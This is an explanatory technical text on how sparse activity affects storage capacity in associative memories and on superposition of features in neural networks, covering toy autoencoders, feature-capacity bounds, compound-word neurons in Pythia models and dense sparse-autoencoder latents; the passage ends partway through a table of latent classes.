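Suppose the network stores $M$ random patterns, and each neuron is on in a given pattern with probability $a$. Let $\xi_i^\mu$ be 1 if neuron $i$ is on in pattern $\mu$ and 0 otherwise. A learning rule due to Tsodyks and Feigelman subtracts the average activity before multiplying:

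$$W_{ij} = \sum_{\mu=1}^{M} (\xi_i^\mu - a)(\xi_j^\mu - a)$$

At $a = \tfrac12$ this is Hopfield's rule, apart from a constant factor. Now set the network to pattern 1. Neuron $i$ receives the input

$$\sum_j W_{ij}\,\xi_j^1 = \underbrace{(\xi_i^1 - a)\sum_j (\xi_j^1 - a)\,\xi_j^1}_{\text{from pattern 1}} \; + \; \underbrace{\sum_{\mu \ge 2} (\xi_i^\mu - a) \sum_j (\xi_j^\mu - a)\,\xi_j^1}_{\text{from the other patterns}}$$

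About $Na$ neurons are on, and each adds $1-a$ to the sum in the first term, so the sum is about $Na(1-a)$. A neuron that should be on therefore receives about that much more input than one that should be off, and this difference is the signal.

The second term is noise with mean zero. Each of the other patterns contributes a factor $\xi_i^\mu - a$, whose variance is $a(1-a)$, times a sum of about $Na$ independent terms with the same variance. For large $M$, the total variance is about $MNa^3(1-a)^2$. Dividing the gap by the noise's standard deviation gives

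$$\frac{Na(1-a)}{a^{3/2}(1-a)\sqrt{MN}} = \sqrt{\frac{N}{aM}}$$

If the fraction of active neurons, $a$, falls from 0.5 to 0.01, the network can store fifty times as many patterns at the same signal-to-noise ratio. The real gain is smaller because sparse patterns need a higher ratio. At $a = 0.01$ there are 99 silent neurons for every active one, so even at a low error rate, false activations can outnumber the correct ones.

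### How many patterns fit

Hopfield estimated that a network of $N$ neurons can remember about $0.15N$ dense patterns before errors become severe. *Bias-Induced Crossover in Absolute Capacity of Dense Associative Memory* (Sakurai, Shimokawa and colleagues, 2026) summarises later analysis, which puts the limit at $0.138N$ if a small fraction of neurons may be wrong. If almost all the patterns must be recalled exactly, the limit is $N/(2\ln N)$, and if every one must be, it is $N/(4\ln N)$. For 10,000 neurons, these limits are 1,380, 543 and 271 patterns.

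Hopfield's original rule fails on sparse patterns, because they are all mostly zeros and so resemble one another. *Information storage in neural networks with low levels of activity* gives a limit of $1 + 1/b^2$ patterns, where $b = 2a - 1$ is the bias of patterns with activity $a$. At 1% activity, the limit is about two patterns. Subtracting the bias, as in the rule above, lets the network store many patterns again.

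We can estimate the capacity of the corrected rule from the signal-to-noise ratio. Place the threshold a fraction $\theta$ of the way up from the average input of a silent neuron to that of an active one. For small $a$, noise switches on a silent neuron with probability of roughly $e^{-\theta^2 N/(2aM)}$. There are nearly $N$ silent neurons and only $Na$ active ones, so this probability has to stay below about $a$, which gives

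$$M \approx \frac{\theta^2 N}{2a\,|\ln a|}$$

Tsodyks and Feigelman's result is the limit as $a$ goes to zero, where the best $\theta$ approaches 1 and the capacity approaches $N/(2a|\ln a|)$, but the convergence is very slow. With a threshold near 1, a little noise would switch off the active neurons. In *Storage capacity of networks with discrete synapses and sparsely encoded memories* (Feng and Brunel, 2021), the best threshold is still only about 0.6 at $a = 0.02$, and simulations with 4,000 neurons agreed well with the theory. At $a = 0.01$ the paper's equation for the threshold gives 0.61, whose square is 0.37, so the limiting formula overestimates the capacity nearly threefold.

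Willshaw, Buneman and Longuet-Higgins (1969), in *Non-Holographic Associative Memory*, had already proposed a simpler network, which links pairs of patterns. A connection is on if its two neurons were active together in at least one stored pair, and off otherwise. After $M$ pairs are stored, a connection is still off with probability about $e^{-a^2M}$, so once $M$ is well above $1/a^2$, nearly all the connections are on and the network can no longer distinguish the memories.

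According to *Binary Sparse Codes* (Ramos, SaCouto and Wichert, 2026), Palm showed in 1980 that such a network stores the most pairs when about $\log_2 N$ of its $N$ neurons are active, or 13 out of 10,000. With half the connections on, a neuron that should stay silent has connections from all 13 active neurons with probability $1/2^{13}$, so each recall switches on about one wrong neuron. The network then stores $0.69/a^2$ pairs, where $a$ is the fraction of neurons that are active, or about 410,000 pairs in this example.

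### Patterns against bits

These pattern counts exaggerate the advantage, because a sparse pattern carries less information. A pattern of $N$ neurons carries

$$-N\left[a\log_2 a + (1-a)\log_2(1-a)\right] \text{ bits}$$

This is 10,000 bits for 10,000 neurons at $a = 0.5$, but only 808 at $a = 0.01$. The table compares networks of that size, counting $N^2$, or 100 million, connections. It assumes exact recall and counts only the output pattern of each Willshaw pair.

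| Network | Fraction active | Patterns | Bits per pattern | Bits per connection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopfield | 0.5 | 1,380 | 10,000 | 0.14 |
| Tsodyks–Feigelman | 0.01 | about 40,000 | 808 | 0.33 |
| Willshaw | 0.0013 | about 410,000 | 140 | 0.57 |

Reducing activity from 50% to 1% multiplies the number of patterns by 29 but the stored information by only 2.4. At 1% activity, the limiting formula would have given 109,000 patterns instead of 40,000. For the Tsodyks–Feigelman rule, the information per connection has an upper bound as $a$ goes to zero, which the limiting formula puts at $1/(2\ln 2)$, or about 0.72 bits.

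Even this smaller advantage depends on the learning rule. Feng and Brunel compare each rule with the most that any choice of connections could store. For dense patterns, the upper bound is $2N$ patterns, or 2 bits per connection, about 14 times what Hopfield's rule reaches. The bound on bits per connection falls as patterns become sparser. Sparse activity therefore lets a simple rule come close to the optimum, but a network with ideal connections would store more information in dense patterns. This matters for trained networks because gradient descent is not restricted to adding up products of activities.

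### Which networks gain from sparseness

Rolls and Treves (1990), in *The relative advantages of sparse versus distributed encoding for associative neuronal networks*, asked which kinds of network benefit from sparse codes. They began with neurons whose output is proportional to their input. A plain Hebbian rule adds up products of activities without subtracting anything. Because firing rates cannot be negative, two patterns stored with this rule avoid cross-talk only if they share no active neurons. At most $1/a$ patterns can meet this condition, which is 2 at $a = 0.5$ and 100 at $a = 0.01$. But if the rule subtracts the average input activity, up to $N$ patterns can be free of cross-talk at any level of activity, so sparseness gives no advantage.

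For neurons with a threshold, Rolls and Treves found that sparseness helped under every learning rule they considered. With the plain Hebbian rule, the number of distinguishable patterns can grow as $1/a^2$. If the rule subtracts the average, the number grows with $N$ and can far exceed it, provided that both the input and the output patterns are sparse. The threshold helps by discarding small amounts of noise, as it does with overlapping features. Rolls and Treves didn't recommend using one neuron per memory, because the network would lose its tolerance of damage and its ability to complete partial cues.

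The benefit of sparse coding also depends on the task. A network that only has to judge whether it has seen a pattern before can handle many times more patterns than one that has to recall them. Brown (2002), in *The restricted influence of sparseness of coding on the capacity of familiarity discrimination networks*, examined three published models of this task. Sparser coding raised capacity in a simplified version of one model and lowered it in a simplified version of another. The third could be set up so that sparseness made no difference. A likely reason is that a familiarity judgement can pool evidence from all the neurons, whereas recall needs nearly every neuron to be correct.

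Very sparse activity can also make it harder for a network to generalise. It gives similar inputs distinct patterns, which helps the network tell them apart, but it may give distinct patterns to two noisy versions of the same input as well. Barak, Rigotti and Fusi (2013) studied this trade-off in neurons that respond to combinations of inputs, and found that an intermediate level of activity balances discrimination against generalisation.

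Kang and Toyoizumi (2023), in *A Hopfield-like network with complementary encodings of memories*, built a network that stores each memory, an example of some concept, both as a sparse pattern unrelated to any other and as a dense pattern similar to those of the same concept. As examples accumulate, the dense patterns merge into a representation of the concept, while the sparse ones stay distinct. The network then retrieves the concept if its threshold is low and the example if it is high. For one choice of settings, the capacity for sparse examples was highest at about 1.6% activity. Sparser patterns interfered less with one another, but the dense patterns overwhelmed them more easily.

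### Higher-order interactions

The networks above connect neurons in pairs, while each connection in a higher-order network joins $n$ neurons and responds to the product of their activities. Hopfield's network effectively squares the overlap between its current state and each stored pattern. A higher-order network raises the overlap to the power $n$, which makes small accidental overlaps matter less. With dense patterns, its capacity grows as $N^{n-1}$ if some errors are acceptable. Sakurai and colleagues note that a version with continuous activations is closely related to the attention mechanism in transformers.

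Löwe and Vermet (2026), in *On associative neural networks for sparse patterns with large capacities*, combined this with sparse activity in higher-order versions of the Willshaw network and a similar one by Amari. They proved that, with about $\ln N$ active neurons per pattern, the networks can store on the order of $N^n/(\ln N)^n$ patterns, in the sense that any given stored pattern is very likely to be stable. The proof doesn't show that all the patterns are stable at once, or that the network can repair a damaged cue.

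The number of connections also grows, to roughly $N^n/n!$, which is 170 billion for $n = 3$ and 10,000 neurons. Since each pattern carries information on the order of $(\ln N)^2$, the information per connection scales as $(\ln N)^{2-n}$. For $n = 3$, this ratio falls slowly as the network grows, so the extra patterns come from having more connections rather than from using them more efficiently.

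Moderately sparse patterns can reduce the capacity of a higher-order network. Sakurai and colleagues found that, for $n = 4$, the capacity for almost error-free storage falls from order $N^3/\ln N$ when half the neurons are on to at most order $N^2$ when any fixed smaller fraction is on. Subtracting the average activity is no longer enough to prevent this, because the noise from other patterns has a non-zero mean that tends to switch on neurons that should be off. Adding a term that cancels this mean restores the original scaling, at least within their Gaussian approximation.

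*Dense Associative Memory with biased patterns* (2026) gives a heuristic argument that capacity still grows as $N^{n-1}$, with a factor $(1-b^2)^n$ that depends on the bias $b$. The two results are compatible because, as Sakurai and colleagues explain, the other analysis allows a fraction of the neurons to be wrong, and its model already includes a term that controls average activity. Neither contradicts the result of Löwe and Vermet, who assume that the fraction of active neurons shrinks as the network grows.

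### From stored patterns to learned features

Brains also have reason to keep activity sparse because it uses energy. Ramos and colleagues cite an estimate by Attwell and Laughlin that the brain's energy supply can support at most about 15% of neurons being active at once, and a stricter one by Lennie that puts the limit well below 1% of cortical neurons. This argument doesn't apply directly to artificial networks, because a processor that multiplies full matrices does the same work for a zero as for any other number. The argument also concerns active neurons rather than active features.

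The signal-to-noise calculation carries over better. Take $d$ features with random directions of length 1 in $m$ dimensions, each with the value 1 with a small probability $p$ and 0 otherwise. The squared overlap between two directions averages $1/m$, so the cross-talk in one reading has a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{pd/m}$. An active feature adds 1 to its own reading, so the ratio is

$$\sqrt{\frac{m}{pd}}$$

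This is the earlier formula with dimensions in place of neurons, features in place of patterns, and $p$ in place of $a$. As before, rarer activity helps only if a threshold removes the noise.

But $p$ and $a$ measure different things, so we can't infer from the memory results whether features are rare. Sparse neuron activity also doesn't bring the patterns' directions closer to right angles. Once we subtract the average activity, the cosine between two random patterns has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt N$ whatever the value of $a$. For 10,000 neurons, this is 0.01 for both dense and sparse patterns.

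An associative memory also stores its patterns in about $N^2$ connections, and its neurons only have to represent one pattern at a time, whereas a layer's activation vector has to represent every feature active on the current input using only $m$ numbers. A memory with 10,000 neurons that holds 40,000 patterns is therefore not evidence that a layer with 10,000 dimensions can represent 40,000 features. The capacity formulas also assume random patterns and a fixed learning rule, but training can adjust both the feature directions and the weights that read them.

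## The case that sparsity lets networks pack many features into few dimensions

Elhage and colleagues studied networks that learn the feature directions and their readout together. They propose that a trained network is a noisy approximation of a much larger one, which has a separate neuron for every feature. Nearly all of the larger network's neurons are inactive on any one input. The smaller network stores the same features in fewer dimensions, which is worthwhile if the occasional interference does less harm than leaving features out.

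### Two features in one dimension

Shi and colleagues work through the smallest case, two independent features that share one dimension. Each feature is 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise. Their directions are $+1$ and $-1$, so the activation is $h = f_1 - f_2$. $\mathrm{ReLU}(h)$ reads out feature 1, and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-h)$ reads out feature 2. The table gives the probabilities for $p = 0.05$.

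| Active features | Probability | $h$ | Readings | Total squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 0.9025 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| feature 1 | 0.0475 | 1 | 1, 0 | 0 |
| feature 2 | 0.0475 | −1 | 0, 1 | 0 |
| both | 0.0025 | 0 | 0, 0 | 2 |

The readout fails only when both features are active, so its average error is $2p^2$, or 0.005. Using the dimension for feature 1 alone and always reading feature 2 as zero gives an error of $p$, or 0.05, which is ten times as large.

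By this comparison, sharing is better whenever $p < \tfrac12$. But the comparison slightly favours sharing, because a network could reduce its error by outputting the average value of the feature it dropped. Its error would then be $p(1-p)$, or 0.0475, and sharing would be better only when $p < \tfrac13$.

We can also ask how much of each feature's variance the readout explains. The error per feature is $p^2$ and the variance is $p(1-p)$, so

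$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{p^2}{p(1-p)} = 1 - \frac{p}{1-p}$$

This is 0.947 at $p = 0.05$ and approaches 1 as the features become rarer. For a linear readout, it is at most $\tfrac12$ however rare the features are, because the two features always contribute equally to the variance of $h$. At $p = 0.05$, the best linear estimate of feature 1 is $h/2 + 0.05$, which gives 0.55 when only feature 1 is active and −0.45 when only feature 2 is. As Shi and colleagues point out, a low score from a linear probe therefore doesn't prove that a feature is missing.

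If the features differ in importance, so that errors on feature 2 are weighted $I$ times as heavily as errors on feature 1, sharing gives a loss of $(1+I)p^2$. Dropping the less important feature gives a loss of $p$ times the smaller of 1 and $I$. With equal importance, the threshold is again $p = \tfrac12$, but if one feature matters ten times as much as the other, sharing is better only when $p < \tfrac1{11}$. Depending on $p$ and $I$, the network therefore drops feature 2, stores it in a shared dimension or gives it the dimension to itself.

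### The toy autoencoder

Elhage and colleagues tested larger cases with a small autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then tries to reproduce it. The input is a list of $d$ feature values, each of which is zero with probability $1-p$ and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network computes

$$h = Wf, \qquad f' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top h + b)$$

Column $i$ of $W$ is the direction $w_i$, which also serves as the readout vector for feature $i$, and $b$ is a list of offsets. Training minimises the average of

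$$L = \sum_{i=1}^{d} I_i\,(f_i - f'_i)^2$$

where $I_i$ is the importance of feature $i$. The great advantage of this setup is that the experimenters know the true features, because they made them.

In one experiment, the network had to store five features of unequal importance in two dimensions. When the features were dense, it gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the other three. When each feature was zero 80% of the time, the network stored the top four in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions, and dropped the fifth. At 90%, it stored all five as the corners of a pentagon.

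A sweep with 20 features and five dimensions gave a similar result. Each feature was 0.7 times as important as the one before. As features became rarer, the less important ones began to share dimensions first, and the most important ones kept their own for longer. The pattern was similar with 80 features in 20 dimensions. Without the final ReLU, the five-dimensional network stored only the five most important features, regardless of sparsity.

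The ReLU matters because it changes the cost of overlap. In the linear network, the loss behaves roughly like

$$\sum_i I_i\,(1 - \lVert w_i\rVert^2)^2 + \sum_{i \ne j} I_j\,(w_i \cdot w_j)^2$$

The first term falls as the network represents more features, and the second grows as their directions overlap. Positive and negative overlaps increase the loss equally, and storing more than $m$ features never lowers the total loss.

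When features are very rare, most inputs that contain any feature contain only one. If feature $i$ is active alone with the value 1, the squared error in the reading of feature $j$ is $\mathrm{ReLU}(w_i \cdot w_j + b_j)^2$, which is zero whenever the overlap $w_i \cdot w_j$ plus the offset $b_j$ is negative. Features more than a right angle apart can therefore share dimensions without interfering until they are active together.

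A negative offset can also remove the interference from a positive overlap, but it makes weaker features read too low. Neighbouring directions in a pentagon are 72 degrees apart, and the cosine of that angle is 0.31. Suppose every direction has a squared length of 1.45 and every offset is −0.45. A feature with the value 1 then gives a reading of $1.45 - 0.45 = 1$, while its neighbours' readings are $1.45 \times 0.31 - 0.45 = 0$. But a feature with the value 0.5 gives a reading of only 0.28. The networks that learned pentagons also had slightly negative offsets, with longer directions to compensate.

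Elhage and colleagues returned to the case of two features and one dimension to map the boundaries between the three outcomes. They varied the importance of the second feature from 0.1 to 10 times that of the first, and $p$ from 1 to 0.01, and trained ten networks at each setting. The boundaries were fairly sharp. They also appeared in a calculation of the loss for each outcome, in which the outcome with the lowest loss changes abruptly at each boundary.

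In a comment published with the paper, Tom McGrath of DeepMind solved this case exactly for networks without offsets. He found another arrangement, which occurs when both features are common and important. They point the same way and so share a dimension, but the network can't distinguish them or recover either one well.

### Pairs, triangles and pentagons

When the features were equally important, their directions formed regular shapes. Elhage and colleagues trained networks with 400 features and 30 dimensions at many levels of sparsity, then divided the number of dimensions by the number of features stored. The result stayed close to $\tfrac12$ over a wide range of sparsity, because the network stored features in opposite pairs. Other levels of sparsity produced other shapes.

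| Arrangement | Features | Dimensions | Dimensions per feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | 3/4 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | 2/3 |
| Opposite pair | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 2/5 |
| Square antiprism (a cube with one face twisted) | 8 | 3 | 3/8 |

A 30-dimensional layer holds many of these shapes in perpendicular subspaces, so each feature interferes only with the few others in its own shape. This also makes it less likely that several interfering features are active at once.

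The shapes depend on the features being alike. Starting from a pentagon with $p = 0.05$, Elhage and colleagues made one feature rarer. The other four directions moved towards that feature's direction, and once the feature was about 2.5 times rarer than the rest, the best solution dropped it and arranged the other four as two opposite pairs. Training often missed the best solution, so they trained each network several times and kept the version with the lowest loss.

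Correlations between features also changed the arrangement. Features that were always active together took perpendicular directions if there was room, or neighbouring ones if there wasn't. With even less room, the network merged them and stored only their average. Features that never occurred together took opposite directions. In one case, 20 features were split into two groups of ten, and the features within each group were active together. A layer of ten dimensions gave each group its own set of nearly perpendicular directions, and the overlap was mainly between groups. As the features became denser, the solutions grew closer to those of principal component analysis.

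Elhage and colleagues suspect that the regular shapes are partly a quirk of the toy model, but the case for superposition in real networks doesn't depend on the shapes.

### Feature capacity

The last column of the table is an instance of a more general quantity. Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, define the capacity of feature $i$ as

$$C_i = \frac{(w_i \cdot w_i)^2}{\sum_{j} (w_i \cdot w_j)^2}$$

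The capacity $C_i$ is feature $i$'s share of the layer's dimensions. The sum in its definition includes $j = i$, so $C_i$ is 1 if the feature's direction is perpendicular to all the others, and smaller if it overlaps with any of them. For an opposite pair of unit directions, each feature has capacity $1/(1+1) = \tfrac12$. If the network drops a feature, its direction is zero and we set $C_i = 0$.

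These shares cannot add up to more than the width, which we can prove in a few lines. Let $G = W^\top W$, whose entries are the inner products $w_i \cdot w_j$, and let $P$ be the $d \times d$ matrix that projects onto the space spanned by the rows of $W$. Every column of $G$ lies in that space, so $PG = G$. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives

$$G_{ii}^2 = \Big(\sum_j P_{ij}\,G_{ji}\Big)^2 \le \Big(\sum_j P_{ij}^2\Big)\Big(\sum_j G_{ij}^2\Big) = P_{ii} \sum_j G_{ij}^2$$

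The last step holds because $P$ is symmetric and $P^2 = P$. Dividing both sides by the sum on the right gives $C_i \le P_{ii}$. The diagonal entries of a projection add up to the dimension of the space it projects onto, which is at most $m$, so

$$\sum_{i=1}^{d} C_i \le m$$

This bound limits how much of a dimension each feature gets on average, but not the number of features. If the million arrows in a plane mentioned earlier were evenly spread and equal in length, each would have a capacity of two millionths, and their capacities would sum to 2, as the bound allows.

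### When sharing pays

When a network has a fixed total capacity to divide among features, the best allocation depends on how much the loss falls when a feature gets a little more. The network should spread capacity over many features if each addition to a feature helps less than the one before, and concentrate it on a few if each addition helps more.

Scherlis and colleagues worked this out for a network that can be solved exactly. The features are independent, with mean zero and variance 1. The network has to compute $\sum_i v_i f_i^2$, where $v_i$ is the importance of feature $i$, by adding up the squares of its $m$ neurons' inputs and a constant. Let $\kappa$ be the fourth moment, the average of $f_i^4$. The expected loss is

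$$(\kappa - 1)\sum_i (\lVert w_i\rVert^2 - v_i)^2 + 2\sum_{i \ne j}(w_i \cdot w_j)^2$$

The first term is the error in each feature's own contribution. The second comes from products $f_i f_j$ that enter the output only because two directions overlap. When the variance comes from rare, large values, $\kappa$ is high, and the first term then has more weight relative to the second.

Once each direction has the best length for its capacity, the reduction in loss per unit of extra capacity is

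$$2\left(\frac{(\kappa-1)\,v_i}{(\kappa-3)\,C_i + 2}\right)^2$$

If $\kappa$ is above 3, this reduction falls as $C_i$ grows. With $\kappa = 11$ and $v_i = 1$, it drops from 50 at $C_i = 0$ to 2 at $C_i = 1$, so it is better to give many features a small share each. If $\kappa$ is below 3, the reduction rises with $C_i$, for example from 0.5 to 2 when $\kappa = 2$. The best allocation then gives the $m$ most important features a full dimension each and drops the rest.

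Even above the threshold, only features of intermediate importance share dimensions. Features above some level of importance still get a full dimension, and those below that level by a factor of more than $(\kappa-1)/2$ get none.

How sparse features must be for sharing to help depends on how their active values are distributed. If a feature is active with probability $p$ and its active values are uniformly distributed around zero, then $\kappa = 1.8/p$ and sharing helps when $p < 0.6$. At $p = 0.05$, $\kappa$ is 36, and features that differ in importance by a factor of up to 17.5 can share. If the active values all have the same magnitude, positive or negative, then $\kappa = 1/p$ and sharing helps only when $p < \tfrac13$. If they follow a normal distribution, then $\kappa = 3/p$ and sharing helps whenever $p < 1$.

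The value 3 is specific to this quadratic network. In simulations with ReLU and a smooth variant of it, Scherlis and colleagues found similar sharp transitions for denser features and gradual sharing for sparser ones. But the geometry depended on the task. The autoencoder of Elhage and colleagues forms many small groups of features, so one could rotate its axes to make each neuron respond to only a few features. In the quadratic network, all the features that share dimensions form one large group, so every neuron mixes many of them however one rotates the axes.

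### Word senses

Evidence from trained models is less direct because nobody knows the true features. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) credits the first observation of superposition to *Linear algebraic structure of word senses, with applications to polysemy* (Arora, Li and colleagues, 2018). Arora and colleagues found that the embedding of an ambiguous word is roughly a weighted sum of vectors for its separate senses, and that sparse coding can recover those senses. The vector for "tie", for example, would combine the clothing and drawn-match senses.

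This is good evidence that trained vectors can be sums of a few meaningful directions from a larger set. It is weaker evidence about interference, because such an embedding gives a word the same vector in every sentence. The vector for "tie" always contains all the word's senses in fixed proportions, whereas features in the toy models are active on only some inputs.

### Compound words in language models

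Gurnee and colleagues looked for superposition in the neurons of seven Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained linear probes to detect features using only a few neurons, and varied the number allowed. If a probe needs only one neuron to detect a feature, that neuron may be dedicated to it, but if it needs several, the feature may be spread over them.

They tested 21 compound words, such as "social security" and "prime factors", that mean something different from their parts. Many individual neurons distinguished a compound almost perfectly from phrases that contained only one of its two words. But on a much wider range of text, the same neurons responded to many unrelated phrases. For instance, one of the neurons that responded to "prime factors" also responded to "International Coven".

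Combining neurons removed most of this ambiguity. In one layer, Gurnee and colleagues found three neurons that each responded to "social security" and to many other phrases. Some of those phrases activated one neuron more strongly than "social security" did, but few activated all three. The sum of the three activations separated "social security" almost perfectly from every other token combination they observed.

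In the pentagon, longer directions and negative offsets removed the overlap between neighbours. The same method works for any number of on/off features in a plane if only one is active at a time, but more features require larger weights. With 100 evenly spaced directions, the squared length has to be about 507 and the offset about −506. Gurnee and colleagues used a similar construction to predict that neurons involved in superposition would have large input weights and large negative offsets. They found this pattern mainly in the first quarter of the layers. The pattern is only suggestive evidence of superposition, since a neuron that detects a single rare phrase might also need a large negative offset.

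Other features, such as French text and code in the programming language Go, seemed to have dedicated neurons, mostly in the middle layers. Setting the French neuron to zero in the smallest model raised the loss on French text by 8% and left other text almost unaffected. In the largest model, the rise was only 0.2%. This division fits the toy models, where the most important features keep their own dimensions. However, Gurnee and colleagues stress that they cannot rule out that these neurons also respond to other, very rare features.

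### Alternating and simultaneous interference

Gurnee and colleagues distinguish two kinds of interference to explain why compound words are unusually well suited to sharing dimensions. Suppose features A and B are each on or off and their directions have an overlap of 0.3. The reading of A is 1 when only A is active, 0.3 when only B is active, and 1.3 when both are.

Alternating interference occurs when B is active alone and could be mistaken for A. A threshold handles this easily because it only has to separate 0.3 from 1. Simultaneous interference occurs when both features are active, so B raises the readout's input from 1 to 1.3. The readout should give the same output for 1.3 as for 1, since A is present at its normal strength in both cases, but still output zero for 0.3. This is much harder for a ReLU or a similar function, whose output keeps rising with its input.

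Alternating and simultaneous interference also depend differently on sparsity. Exactly one of the two features is active with probability $2p(1-p)$, which is roughly proportional to $p$. The benefit of representing a feature is also roughly proportional to $p$, so making features rarer barely changes the balance between that benefit and alternating interference. Both features are active with probability $p^2$. If $p$ falls from 0.05 to 0.005, alternating cases go from 9.5% of inputs to about 1%, but simultaneous cases go from 0.25% to 0.0025%. Gurnee and colleagues conclude that the loss from simultaneous interference mainly determines whether features share dimensions. The example with two features in one dimension is consistent with this, because its whole error of $2p^2$ comes from the simultaneous case.

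Two different two-word phrases cannot both end at the same token, so their features never interfere by being active at the same time. These features are also either on or off, so a weakly active feature isn't confused with cross-talk from a strong one. Both properties make compound words a natural place to find superposition, but a poor guide to how common it is among features that vary in strength or often occur together.

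### How far the evidence goes

Researchers at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI independently reproduced many of the main toy experiments, and their comments appeared with the original paper. According to Gurnee and colleagues, a 2023 study of memorisation found that toy networks could pack many more on/off features into two dimensions than the five or so typical of continuous features. Memorised examples also never occur together, so it isn't clear how much of the increase came from the features being on/off.

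Superposition is hard to demonstrate in language models mainly because it is a claim about a whole layer. Finding three neurons that jointly detect one phrase doesn't establish how many phrases the layer can distinguish. Gurnee and colleagues argue that this number must exceed the number of neurons. They suggest that GPT-3 probably stores information about more people than it has neurons, roughly 5 million. This is plausible, but it is an estimate of the information in the whole model, which could be spread over many layers, and not a count of the directions in any one layer.

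A feature spread over several neurons can also be a combination of simpler features. Gurnee and colleagues found separate neurons for a person's gender and for whether the person is alive, so a probe for living female football players would need several neurons even if each had a single meaning. The compound-word neurons are more convincing evidence of packing because each responds to many unrelated phrases. Individual neurons also predicted the compound words better than random combinations of neurons did, so the features were not randomly rotated away from the neurons' axes.

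Shi and colleagues propose a stricter test for a known set of features. It compares the error of the shared code with that of the best code of the same width with mutually perpendicular directions, using the best readout of a given type for each. Phase diagrams from toy models show whatever solution training found, so they don't make quite the same comparison.

### What the view predicts

If trained networks pack features together because the features are sparse, rare features should share dimensions more than common ones, and important features should be more likely to have their own dimensions. Elhage and colleagues point to the image classifier InceptionV1, where later layers have a larger fraction of polysemantic neurons and presumably represent more specific, rarer features. They already knew of this pattern, so it is a weaker test than a new prediction would be.

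Readings should also be accurate when only one feature in an overlapping group is active, and fail when several are. A readout with a threshold should outperform a linear one, and by more as features become rarer. Where there are enough dimensions, features that often occur together should have nearly perpendicular directions, while those that exclude each other should have opposite ones.

Elhage and colleagues also predict that mixture-of-experts models, which divide their neurons into blocks and run only a few blocks on each token, have less superposition than ordinary models. Sharing neurons between features is worthwhile partly because an ordinary network computes every neuron, active or not. If inactive neurons required no computation, the network could give each feature its own neuron with almost no extra computation.

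### From the toy model to a language model

Several steps in this argument are assumptions. In the toy model, the experimenters supply a list of separate features, and the activation vector is exactly their weighted sum. A language model may have no such list, and parts of its activations may not be sums of features. The experimenters also choose how sparse and how important the features are. The phase diagrams depend on both properties, but Elhage and colleagues list measuring them in real models as an open problem.

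The objective differs too. The autoencoder's loss penalises errors in every feature it is supposed to store, whereas a language model only has to predict text. A language model might use the sum of two features without separating them, or store a feature at low precision because no later computation depends on its exact value.

The toy model reads features with a single linear step and a ReLU, using the same directions it used to write them. Later layers of a transformer can read a vector in other ways, which could make more features recoverable, but they also have to compute with what they read. Elhage and colleagues trained a small network to compute absolute values with shared neurons, but most of their experiments only test storage. Researchers have used superposition to explain scaling laws and adversarial examples. These explanations work only if interference measurably affects a real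 network's behaviour.

Elhage and colleagues expect superposition and the mixture of dedicated and polysemantic neurons to appear in real networks, but they are much less sure that the geometric shapes and the way these form during training will carry over.

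## The case that learned codes are dense or structured

The packing argument assumes that a layer's features are rare, mostly independent and one-dimensional. Trained networks have features that violate each assumption. A language model can use a token's position in the sentence on every token, so that feature is never rare. "December" and "Christmas" are fairly rare, but they tend to occur together, and a network can exploit this. The days of the week form a circle, which takes two dimensions. If much of what a layer represents is like this, a list of rare one-dimensional features could reconstruct the layer's activations fairly well and still misdescribe what the layer represents.

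### Latents that are active on many tokens

SAE training favours latents that are rarely active, but some are active on 10% to 50% of tokens. It was unclear whether these dense latents were a flaw in the method or reflected something in the network, and some researchers added penalties to remove them. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) studied them in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, mainly using published dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B. They counted a latent as dense if it was active on more than 10% of tokens.

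Dense latents make up a small part of a dictionary but a larger part of its activity. In the model's final layer, 21 dense latents of one type made up 20% of all the dense ones, which implies that about 105 of the 16,384 latents were dense. Each is active on at least a tenth of tokens, so an average token activates more than ten of them. If the dictionary had 50 active latents per token, more than a fifth of them would be dense.

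To find out where dense latents come from, Sun and colleagues trained an SAE on the final layer's activations and removed the subspace spanned by its dense latents. They then trained a new SAE on what was left. As a control, they did the same with an equal number of non-dense latents. The new SAE learned almost no dense latents, while the control still learned many. The result was the same with 16,384 and 32,768 latents. If training made some latents dense regardless of the data, new ones should have appeared in the remaining space. However, the experiment doesn't show that the network itself has dense features in that subspace, because many overlapping sparse features could also make a latent activate often.

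Most of the densest latents come in pairs with opposite directions. Let $u_i$ be latent $i$'s row in the encoder and $D_i$ its direction in the decoder. Sun and colleagues score each latent by

$$s_i = \max_{j \ne i}\; \cos(u_i, u_j)\,\cos(D_i, D_j)$$

which is close to 1 when some other latent is nearly opposite in both. (Two nearly identical latents would also score 1, but none turned up.) Most latents that were active on more than 30% of tokens scored above 0.9. The likely reason is that a latent cannot be negative. If a quantity ranges from −3 to 3 along one direction, the SAE needs one latent for its positive values and another for its negative ones. In the toy autoencoder, an opposite pair was two features sharing a dimension, whereas here it is probably one feature split between two latents.

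Sun and colleagues sorted the dense latents into six classes.

| Class | What the latents follow | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Position | distance from the start of the sentence, paragraph or text | rank correlation with that distance above 0.4 in size |
| Meaningful word | whether the token is a noun, verb, adjective or adverb | AUC of about 0.8 for many latents in early layers |
| Context-binding | the current topic of the text | steering changes the topic of the continuation |
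| Nullspace | directions with little direct effect on the next token | 40% of dense latents in the final layer |
| Alphabet | the first letter of the next token | 20% of dense latents in the final layer |
| Principal component | the direction of greatest variance | a pair with cosine above 0.75 to that direction |

(The AUC measures how well the word type predicts whether the latent is active, with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect prediction.)

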